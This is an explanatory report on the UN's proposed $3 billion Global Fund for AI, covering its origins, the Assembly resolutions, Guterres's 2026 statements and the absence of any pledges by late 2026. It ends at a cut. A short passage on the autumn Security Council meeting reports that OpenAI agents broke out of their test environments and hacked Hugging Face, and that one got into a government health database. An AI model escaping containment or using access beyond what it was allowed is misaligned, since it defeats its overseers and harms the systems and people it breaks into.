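# The UN's proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI: pledges and progress in 2026

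## What did Guterres ask for in New Delhi, and where did the idea come from?

The proposed Global Fund for AI would use voluntary donations to help developing countries acquire the basic means of using artificial intelligence (AI), such as trained people, data and computing power. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), called for the fund on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and set a target of $3 billion. A group of experts he had convened first recommended the fund in September 2024. UN documents call the proposal both "Global Fund on AI" and "Global Fund for AI".

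### The AI divide

The fund is meant to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build, adapt and use AI and those that lack the means. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which made the original proposal, described this gap in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Computing power is the easiest part to count. The report said that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters, and that only one African country hosted any of the top 300. It called this a rough proxy, because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. Data are also concentrated, with about half of the leading health data sets coming from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

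According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Guterres to member states, 59 per cent of those states also had no national AI strategy in 2024, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none. Some of the divide is older than AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), puts internet use at 94 per cent of people in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones.

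In his 2025 financing report, Guterres warned that countries without these means may become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. The UN calls the remedy AI capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, data, compute, models and policies it needs to use AI for its own ends.

### The speech

The New Delhi meeting was the first in its series held in the global South, after summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. Guterres (2026) gave the fund only a few short sentences in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. He warned that without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", so he called for a fund "to build basic capacity in developing countries" in skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He did not explain the last phrase, but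 the 2025 financing report uses "ecosystems" alongside support for universities, start-ups and research institutions, which is probably close to what he meant.

Guterres said the $3 billion target was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He did not name the company, which would need annual revenue of more than $300 billion for this to be true.

Three weeks before Guterres made his request in New Delhi, on 29 January, UN News' *Choose peace over chaos, Guterres urges as he sets out final-year priorities* (2026) had already reported his call for a "Global Fund on AI Capacity Development" with the same $3 billion target. When he presented his priorities for the year to the General Assembly on 15 January, he spoke of the need to bridge the AI divide but did not mention a fund.

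In his New Delhi speech, Guterres did not name a donor, host institution, opening date or governing body for the fund. He also did not say how the money would be divided among the four areas or which countries would receive it first. He had more to report on a separate scheme, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, saying that member states had responded to his call to form it.

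Guterres did not ask technology leaders to pay either. An Agence France-Presse story, which ran as Malay Mail's *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few'* (2026), said he called on "tech tycoons" to support the fund, but the published text contains no such appeal. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported the call for a fund without any request to technology leaders. The AFP reporter may have inferred the appeal from the context. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google took part in the summit, and Guterres measured the target against a technology company's revenue. He also called the sum a small price for something that would benefit "the businesses building AI", which strongly hinted that such companies could afford the fund. But he explicitly asked industry to contribute only to the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and he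 asked the same of governments and civil society.

### What kind of money this would be

All contributions to the fund would be voluntary, unlike payments to the UN's regular budget. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly divides the organisation's expenses among the member states, and each state owes its share. A state that owes at least two full years of dues can lose its vote in the Assembly.

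Even with that sanction, the UN struggles to collect dues. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (January 2026), Guterres called the situation "totally unsustainable". He said that either all countries would have to honour their financial obligations or member states would have to overhaul the financial rules to prevent a budget breakdown. The Global Fund for AI would have no dues, so a government could give nothing without breaking any rule.

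The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which led the work on financing options, already relied heavily on voluntary funding and had secured only a handful of posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The commentary also raised a problem that compulsory dues largely avoid, which is that a donor may have a stake in how the recipient spends the money. It argued that any new AI fund would need to be designed to prevent conflicts of interest.

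Voluntary money also arrives in stages, which headline writers tend to confuse. A pledge is a public promise that the donor has not yet put into a signed agreement. Once the donor signs an agreement with the fund, the sum becomes a commitment. A paid-in contribution is money that the fund has received. If a government announces $100 million at a summit, signs an agreement for $80 million the following year and then transfers $20 million, all three figures are accurate, but the fund can spend only the $20 million. The $3 billion is Guterres's fundraising target, not a total of pledges, commitments or paid-in contributions.

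UN documents use funding terms loosely. The 2025 financing report describes the fund's possible starting size as an "initial commitment" without naming a donor. The same report also surveys other recent announcements, including a $60 billion fund for Africa that the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create in early 2025. Guterres was more cautious about these, writing that much about them remained preliminary and that in several cases nobody had clearly identified where the money would come from.

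### From a floor under the divide to a fund

The proposal began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN set up in October 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. They made seven recommendations in September 2024, the fifth of which was a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide".

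The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence meant "floor" as a minimum, and did not intend to guarantee computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. It broadly argued that some countries cannot get training, compute, models or data without international help, and that paying for one item at a time will not work because compute is useless without skilled people and data. It concluded that a fund should support all of them together, with cash and with in-kind contributions of training, data or computing time.

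The members suggested, for example, that a "relatively modest" fund could help build shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as models for teaching farmers in their own language. Developers could use the same computers to adapt open models with local data. The fund could also pay for high-quality data sets in fields where no company has a commercial reason to assemble them. The members did not name a sum.

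They also hoped it would have political benefits. Countries that built capacity together might get used to cooperating, which would soften geopolitical competition. Countries with different rules would have a reason to develop common templates for governing data and models. The members admitted that market forces and rivalry between states were working against these goals.

Guterres took up the idea at once. In his message for the report's launch, Guterres, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, listed a "Global Fund on AI for the SDGs" among the recommendations and said that he fully supported them. (The SDGs are the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.)

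Member states were more guarded when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024 as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. The compact asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, a request listed as *Objective 5.9* on the UN's tracking page. He was to take the Advisory Body's recommendation into account, consult potential contributors, and make sure that the options complemented the UN's existing funding mechanisms. He could have met the request without proposing a fund, and "financing" in UN usage covers loans, guarantees and equity as well as grants. The UN now marks the task as completed because he submitted the report that member states had asked for.

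That report, dated 2 July 2025, made the recommendation more concrete. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* traces the report to paragraph 63 of the Compact. Guterres put a fund first among the options and gave it an initial size of $1 billion to $3 billion, whereas the Advisory Body had given no figure. In 2024 the Advisory Body had written a good deal about shared international facilities and common rules, but the main aim in 2025 was to bring the countries with the least AI capacity up to a basic national level, which the United Nations called "minimum irreducible" capacity. This meant some skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international cooperation.

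In New Delhi, Guterres still listed skills, data and compute, but no longer mentioned models or national strategies. The $3 billion target was the top of the 2025 range.

### How far the General Assembly encouraged it

Guterres told the summit that he was making his call "encouraged by the General Assembly of the United Nations", but he did not cite a resolution. He could plausibly have been referring to any of four texts, and the Assembly did not call for the fund's creation in any of them.

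The only direct instruction to Guterres on the subject, in the Compact of September 2024, was to develop options. He set them out in his report of July 2025, and the Assembly took up civilian AI the following month. In resolution 79/325 of 26 August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), member states established the scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. They did not mention the fund, but they encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to give money for the panel and the dialogue, on condition that donors make their contributions public.

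Resolution 80/118 of 15 December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development*, comes closest to what Guterres described. In paragraph 17 of 74, the Assembly "takes note of" the 2025 financing report and adds that the report took into account, among other things, the recommendation on a Global Fund on AI. The Assembly declared in a 2001 decision that "takes note of" is neutral and signals neither approval nor disapproval.

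In paragraph 9 of the same resolution, the Assembly welcomed the start of operations at the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, a UN body that supports science and technology in the poorest states, and invited governments, foundations and companies to contribute to it. It did not welcome the Global Fund for AI or invite donations to it. In paragraph 18, straight after mentioning the fund, the Assembly stressed the importance of more investment in AI capacity-building, particularly from the private sector and philanthropy. But it spoke of using "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" and did not ask for a new one.

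Two days later, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173, the result of a 20-year review of the UN's work on the information society. This time the Assembly did use the word "encourage" about AI capacity-building, in reference to international partnerships that provide training and widen access to open models, data and compute. That agenda overlaps with the four areas in the speech. None of the resolution's 127 paragraphs mentions the fund, including the four on AI (84 to 87). In the section on finance, which concerns digital development in general, member states invited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, to set up a task force on strengthening financial mechanisms, with its results due in 2027.

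Guterres most probably had the Compact's request in mind, perhaps together with the December reference in resolution 80/118. Another resolution from those months may contain stronger wording, though neither the speech nor UN News' account of it refers to one. "Encouraged" can also mean heartened, and he had some grounds for saying so in that looser sense, because member states had asked him for options, received them without objection in the December text, and repeatedly declared that the AI divide needed closing. He himself decided to turn one of those options into a public appeal for $3 billion.

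## What did the UN do about the fund after February 2026?

In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for the fund. Web and news searches up to early December found no such recommendations and no announcement that the fund had opened. A separate UN network of national centres for AI capacity-building made more progress, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July.

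### February to June

No UN statement about the fund turned up from the four months after the New Delhi summit. The UN's most visible work on AI in that period concerned two bodies that the General Assembly had set up in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the technology's effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

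The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, met the General Assembly on 19 June. Bengio described the meeting to reporters on 1 July, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Noon Briefing by Stéphane Dujarric, Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026). He said that member states had asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and sovereignty, and that he saw no simple solution that each country could carry out alone. A Reuters reporter asked whether this would take "some kind of broader initiative". "I didn't say it, but yeah," Bengio replied. Neither Bengio nor the reporter mentioned the fund, and Bengio was unlikely to go further because the panel does not recommend policies.

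At the end of June, the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of a change to the UN's financial rules that Guterres had long requested. Under the trial, the UN will return unspent money to member states only if it actually holds the cash. Dujarric told a UN briefing that the old rule would have required the UN to return $224 million of peacekeeping money immediately and nearly $900 million more by June 2027. The change eased pressure on the UN's own budgets, which member states must pay into, but raised no money for the Global Fund for AI.

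### Three promises in July

Guterres returned to capacity-building on 1 July, when he introduced the panel's first report to the press. He said he would "soon" make proposals for giving countries the means to "adequately deal with this technology" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He did not use the word "fund", and he could equally have meant training or the network of centres.

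Guterres was more specific five days later, when he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. He said he would "shortly submit" his "recommendations for a Global Fund for AI" to the General Assembly (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The fund was to build "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere". He told member states to "back the Fund" and asked them for resources, partnerships and expertise.

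This is the clearest official statement about the fund after February. By naming the Assembly as the recipient, Guterres implied that he wanted member states to decide on the fund, or at least take a position. But he did not repeat the $3 billion target, and he dropped "inclusive ecosystems", the fourth item on his New Delhi list. He also used a different comparison, saying that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" beside it.

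The Dialogue exists for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so it could not create the fund itself. One proposed theme was closing gaps in AI capacity, with a view to using "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". The Assembly had used the same phrase in December 2025, when it took note of the financing report without asking for a new fund.

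The co-chairs of the Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, later published a summary of the two days. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, described it briefly in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs noted calls for greater investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They also stressed that developing countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. The fund does not appear in CADE's account, which is only a few paragraphs long, but the co-chairs may well have mentioned it in the summary itself. Even if they did, the summary would not commit any government to pay, because it only records a discussion. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in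 May 2027.

The latest official statement found on the fund is from 17 July, when Guterres spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He welcomed the nominations to the network of centres and said he would "soon put forward recommendations" for a Global Fund for AI "with the same purpose" (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General*). He asked the audience to support both. Again he gave no sum or date, and this time he did not say who would receive the recommendations. A UN News story on the speech, carried by Global Issues as *Guterres* (2026), reported the promise without adding any detail.

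### Safety takes over in the autumn

Guterres mostly talked about the dangers of AI in his autumn statements. At a press conference on 16 September, before the General Assembly's high-level week, he called for guardrails and said that isolated voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. UN News led with these threats in a story that Global Issues republished as *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Guterres could have raised the fund when he discussed inequality, but Xinhua did not report any mention of it.

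Guterres gave his final annual address to the Assembly on 22 September. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski 2026, Reuters) reports that he urged leaders to regulate AI, end wars, focus on climate change and overhaul UN institutions. The fund is not among these main points, but that is weak evidence that he didn't mention it. Each of his July speeches had only a sentence or two about the fund, and a news agency could easily leave out a passage that short.

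National leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements that week, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's scientific panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

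After incidents like these, safety unsurprisingly crowded out a fund for basic skills and computing power. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving forward through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new processes. It did not single out the fund in that overview.

The Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, was more closely related to the fund's subject. When it ended on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors. The summit's call to action urged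 more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

This was close to what the Advisory Body had wanted in 2024 from a fund, but the Global Fund for AI does not appear in Xinhua's report. Participants may have seen the regional pools as something the fund could pay for, or as an alternative to it.

### Did Guterres publish the recommendations?

The web and news searches found no recommendations from 2026, no document number and no account of what the Assembly would have to decide. They did not include the UN's Official Document System, its database of formal documents, so the UN could have issued a report there that no news outlet covered.

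It is more likely that Guterres had not published the recommendations by early December. He had promoted them at two large international meetings and would have had good reason to announce their publication. On 11 November, five members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, reviewed his record on AI in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). They listed the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General would need to build on. They said Guterres had announced it at the Geneva Dialogue, although he had been calling for it since January, and they mentioned no recommendations when they discussed it.

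A reader who looks for the recommendations will probably find the 2025 financing report instead, which also concerns the fund and also dates from July. The United Nations library lists that report as A/79/966, where "79" refers to the Assembly's 79th session. Guterres was speaking a year later, and in the future tense, so he must have meant a new document. A report from the summer of 2026 would normally have a symbol beginning A/80, and one from the session that opened in September would begin A/81.

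The 2025 report also had a mandate from member states, who had requested it in the Global Digital Compact. The UN tracking page lists a lead office and a deadline of 25 September 2025. Even then, the text reached the UN's conference services late, according to a footnote in the UN report. No similar request turned up for the 2026 recommendations. Guterres seems to have promised them on his own initiative, so he had no formal deadline, and a successor could probably drop them without disobeying the General Assembly.

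### Why the network of centres could go ahead

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building also grew out of the Advisory Body's 2024 report, where the network was the fourth recommendation and the fund was the fifth. Guterres treated them as separate proposals from the start. In his message for the report's launch, he described the fund as a way to bridge the AI divide and the network as a way to build skills and expertise.

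Under the Advisory Body's plan, as summarised by GZERO Media, centres would provide researchers and social entrepreneurs with expertise, training data and computing power. The network would also develop online material for university students and offer fellowships at academic institutions and technology companies. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) likewise listed training, resources and data sets. For example, a researcher building a model to spot crop disease might get advice, suitable images and some computing time from a centre in another country.

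Guterres was vaguer about the version he launched in 2026. He said in Geneva that the network would build on existing initiatives, share knowledge, promote cooperation and widen access to capacity-building, particularly for developing countries. He did not specify in either July speech what a nominated centre has to provide, or who pays when it helps people from abroad. China was the only nominating country he named in Shanghai. A nomination shows only that a government has put an institution forward, and the institution may not yet have trained anyone or shared any computing time through the network.

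That first step costs little, which is probably why the network could advance while the fund did not. A government can nominate an institute it already pays for. Nobody needs to raise money from donors, choose an organisation to hold it, or settle who decides how to spend it. Guterres could begin by writing to governments, and more than 20 answered. The approach also suited the Assembly's preference for existing mechanisms.

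However, the network's centres can share only what their own governments and funders have given them. If no new money reaches the network, the countries with the least AI capacity will depend on whatever the centres can spare and choose to offer.

### Who will succeed Guterres?

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Council's recommendation. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* sets out the earlier stages, including public dialogues with all the candidates.

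A candidate for secretary-general needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The Council tests support through straw polls, in which members secretly mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". It held the tenth on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 "encourage" votes and four "discourage" votes, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). But two of the four came from permanent members, and either could block her in a formal vote.

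Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had less support overall, with eight votes to five, but only one permanent member discouraged her, down from three in the poll of 20 November. AsiaOne reported that Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thought most diplomats were now concentrating on these two. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who runs the UN's nuclear agency, were still in the race.

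I found no statement about the Global Fund for AI by any of these four candidates. Grynspan's current job is in trade and development, which is close to the issue of the AI divide, but that is little indication of whether she would take up Guterres's appeal for money.

The UN may also start 2027 without a new leader. Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter has no provision for what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a candidate. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year but that they might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats have speculated that a current under-secretary-general could run the organisation as a caretaker. A caretaker could presumably send the Assembly any recommendations Guterres leaves, but would be poorly placed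 to persuade governments to put $3 billion into a new fund.

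## Who pledged money, and how much had been raised by late 2026?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public pledge, signed commitment or paid-in contribution to the Global Fund for AI from any government, company, foundation or development bank. The known total raised towards the $3 billion target is therefore zero. Donors probably could not have paid in, because there is no sign that the UN had opened an account for the fund or chosen an organisation to hold its money. Several governments and foundations did pay for other UN work on AI and digital policy, which is easy to mistake for support for the fund. Most of the publicly recorded money for that other work went to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, which had raised $8.6 million since 2023.

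### How thorough was the search?

The search for pledges consisted of one general web search, two news searches and a reading of the 2025 reports of the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, which manages many of the UN's pooled funds (funds that combine money from several donors under shared rules). It did not cover donors' own websites, the office's live list of funds, or national leaders' speeches at the General Assembly's high-level week in September.

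A small pledge could still have gone unnoticed. A foreign ministry could have announced a few million dollars on its own website, in its own language, without any news agency reporting it. A minister could have promised money in one of the many speeches at the Geneva Dialogue in July. Governments may also have told UN officials privately what they would be willing to give. Such talks are normal before a new fund opens and usually stay private, so a government can drop an assurance without the public knowing.

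A large pledge would have been much harder to miss, since Guterres had good reason to publicise one. In his Shanghai speech in July, he welcomed the nominations to the network of centres and asked for support for the fund. That would have been an obvious time to thank a donor, but the UN News story carried by Global Issues does not mention one.

There is less evidence for the months after July. The Bridgetown summit in November would have been a natural place to announce a pledge. It called for investment from governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations, the groups the fund would depend on, but Xinhua did not report any promise of money in response.

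It is therefore very unlikely that anyone publicly pledged a substantial part of the $3 billion target, though a minor pledge is possible.

### Could a donor have paid into the fund?

Donors can pledge money to a fund before it exists, but they cannot pay until someone can receive the money. In the UN's usual arrangement, the UN organisations that will spend the money first sign a memorandum of understanding with an administrative agent. Each donor then signs its own agreement with the agent and transfers the money to it. The agent holds the money until a steering committee decides which projects to support, then sends it to the organisations that will carry them out.

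The searches found no memorandum, model donor agreement, named agent or account for the Global Fund for AI. In July, Guterres was still promising to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund, and it would have been odd to collect money before member states had seen them. The UN could have opened an account later in the year without publicity, though a fund seeking $3 billion has little reason to open quietly. The trust fund office's live list would be the place to check.

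Paperwork was probably not the obstacle. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office had 113 active funds in 2025, 11 of them new that year, according to its *Key Trends in MPTFO-Administered Funds in 2025*. The office publicised the signing of a memorandum for one biodiversity fund, the Cali Fund, in Rome in February 2025, during a UN biodiversity conference. The UN clearly knows how to set up a pooled fund once the parties agree on what it is for and who will run it, but they had not publicly agreed on either for the Global Fund for AI.

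A government that wanted to help early could have asked to contribute to the Digital Cooperation Fund, which already had an agent, signed agreements and a section for AI. But that fund had different purposes, and Guterres could not have counted the money towards his $3 billion unless the two funds were later linked.

### The Digital Cooperation Fund

The UN launched the Digital Cooperation Fund in 2023 to pay for joint projects by UN organisations on digital policy. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, chairs its steering committee. His office also led the work on financing options for AI capacity-building, which makes the fund easier to confuse with the proposed Global Fund for AI.

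The Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), gives "total commitments" of $8.6 million from 12 donors as of March 2026. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that donors had already paid in $8,580,135 by the end of 2025. This rounds to the same total, so the donors had paid essentially all of their commitments. The dates below come from the annual report and the amounts from the financial statement.

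| Donor | First listed | Paid in by end of 2024 | Paid in during 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | October 2024 | $1,250,000 | $750,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Co-Develop (through Global Impact) | November 2023 | $1,175,200 | none | $1,175,200 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | $1,081,081 | none | $1,081,081 |
| Switzerland | February 2024 | $509,480 | $270,417 | $779,897 |
| Germany | December 2023 | $753,086 | none | $753,086 |
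| Omidyar Network Fund | November 2023 | $350,000 | $400,000 | $750,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | September 2024 | $648,000 | none | $648,000 |
| Finland | February 2024 | $545,291 | none | $545,291 |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2024 | $500,000 | none | $500,000 |
| Italy | December 2023 | $217,700 | none | $217,700 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | $110,000 | none | $110,000 |
| Czech Republic | November 2023 | $19,880 | none | $19,880 |
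| All donors | | $7,159,718 | $1,420,417 | $8,580,135 |

The two documents give the same amount for every donor except Singapore, which the annual report lists at $108,900, exactly one per cent less than the other document. The trust fund office's fees are also one per cent of all contributions, so the annual report most likely shows Singapore's contribution after the fee and everyone else's before it.

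None of this money was for the Global Fund for AI. All of it had arrived by the end of 2025, before Guterres made his appeal in New Delhi, and the annual report does not mention the proposed fund. The $8.6 million is about 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion target.

The Digital Cooperation Fund also has different purposes. Its AI section is about governance, and in 2025 it paid to keep scientists and policy experts involved while member states negotiated the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Another section promotes safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as digital identity and payment systems. Nine countries were applying these safeguards and 16 more had asked for help. The fund also supports a network of mayors, a UN liaison project in Geneva and work on open-source software. Developing countries might benefit from any of this work, but the annual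 report lists no programme to buy computing power or train large numbers of people in AI, both of which Guterres wanted the new fund to pay for.

By the end of 2025, the trust fund office had passed on $5.7 million to four UN organisations. The largest share, $2.8 million, went to the UN Office for Project Services, which manages projects for other parts of the UN. About $3.1 million remained. The statement does not break down the spending by theme, so the share that went to AI is not public.

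### What the small fund suggests about the large one

The Digital Cooperation Fund's record is not encouraging for a much larger appeal. In 2025, the first full year after member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, it attracted no new donors. Three existing donors gave more, and total contributions came to $1.4 million, about a fifth of what the fund had received by the end of 2024. Some of that fall is natural, because a new fund often collects its founding donors' money early. But the fund was still seeking $4 million for the next phase of the infrastructure safeguards, $2 million for the mayors' network and $1.5 million for open-source software. The $7.5 million total is nearly as much as the fund had raised since it began.

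The donors to this fund are nine governments and three philanthropic organisations, which gave about 46 per cent of the money. No technology company or development bank is on the list. Companies might still support the Global Fund for AI, since they may see more benefit in a fund that buys computing power than in one that supports negotiations. But this fund had no corporate donors whom Guterres could ask to give more.

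The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's funds together received $818 million from 67 contributors in 2025, down 8.5 per cent from 2024, according to its *Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (MPTFO) 2025 Highlights* (2026). The Global Fund for AI would need more than three and a half times that amount, and Guterres was asking for this new money when donors were giving the UN's pooled funds less.

### Who paid for the scientific panel?

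The UN's scientific panel on AI did receive voluntary contributions in 2026. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), its secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropic fund of eBay's founder, for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The secretariat gives no amounts and does not say which donors gave money and which gave help such as staff or meeting facilities.

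The Digital Cooperation Fund is seeking money for the panel, but its list of donors only partly overlaps with the panel's. Germany and the Omidyar Network Fund are on both lists, while Japan and Spain are only on the panel's. The Digital Cooperation Fund's list runs to March 2026, when the panel first met, so Japan and Spain must have paid later, used another channel or given help in kind. Some of the $400,000 that the Omidyar Network Fund paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund in 2025 may have been meant for the panel, but neither document shows whether it was.

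A list of names arguably meets the General Assembly's condition that donors make their contributions public, but it leaves out what a reader would need to judge a donor's influence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had published neither the amounts nor any conditions attached to them. They stressed that this was not evidence that donors had captured the panel. But they found it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth. They wanted donors to put their money into a common pool, so that no government's support could be matched to a particular piece of the panel's work. (Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body that first proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press,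 which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts.)

The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the UN's *FAQ* page on the panel, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN to publish those disclosures as well.

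These contributions show that a few donors were willing to fund the UN's work on AI in 2026, but they are weak evidence of support for the Global Fund for AI. A panel that meets mostly online costs far less than computing centres in dozens of countries, and Germany, Japan and Spain promised nothing further by supporting the panel.

### Who paid for the Global Dialogue?

Even less is public about donations for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly encouraged donors to help people from developing countries attend, and the Digital Cooperation Fund is raising money for the travel of "a limited number of eligible candidates" but has not published a target. A web search for the Dialogue's donors found no names or amounts, although donors may well have helped some participants travel to Geneva.

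The trust fund office's statement for 2026 should appear around May 2027, since its 2025 statement is dated May 2026. It would show any cash that donors paid through the Digital Cooperation Fund in 2026, including money for the panel or for travel to Geneva, but not in-kind help or anything paid through another channel.

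## Why $3 billion, and where would it come from?

Guterres's 2025 financing report gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund. He expected that amount to move a group of countries with very little AI capacity up one level within two to four years. I found no published costing for the range. He wanted governments and foundations to provide the core funding, and also suggested contributions from technology companies, loans from development banks, bonds and debt relief. Most of these additional sources would either depend on voluntary payments from companies or require governments to pay.

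### The five tiers

The United Nations' 2025 financing report sets out five AI maturity tiers, which reflect a country's compute, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international cooperation and digital economy.

| Tier | What a country typically has | What it needs to reach the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, little compute, few usable data sets, very few experts and usually no national strategy | Minimum irreducible AI capacity, a strategy with a phased plan and a national AI centre |
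| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or government, pilot projects in health, education or farming, and a small pool of professionals | More compute, a choice of priority sectors and uses that demonstrably work |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-scale compute such as a national data centre, better university courses and some start-ups | Larger compute and data infrastructure, money for start-ups and a place for AI in economic planning |
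| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in business and public services, stable power and access to advanced cloud systems | The skills and hardware to train large models, and frontier research |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own foundation models, leading research and large domestic compute | |

Guterres wanted the fund to start with tier 0 and include tier 1 where appropriate. He expected most of these countries to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states, but he did not assign any country to a tier. Private lenders and investors mostly avoid tiers 0 and 1 because the likely returns are too low for the risk. This is his main argument for using public and charitable money there.

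A country leaves tier 0 by acquiring minimum irreducible AI capacity, which can be quite modest. The compute could be a small local installation supplemented by cloud services. For models, the country only needs to be able to reuse ones that others have trained.

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a system that answers farmers' questions in a local language. The ministry would need a few people who can adapt an open model, some time on suitable processors and enough text in that language. A national AI centre would manage the shared equipment, run training and work out what other ministries need.

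The UN expects this minimum to be similar in size in every country, at least in the early stages. That is plausible for a strategy, a small computing facility and a core team, but less so for training people, since Ethiopia has more than 100 million people and Tuvalu has about 10,000.

### Is there a costing behind the range?

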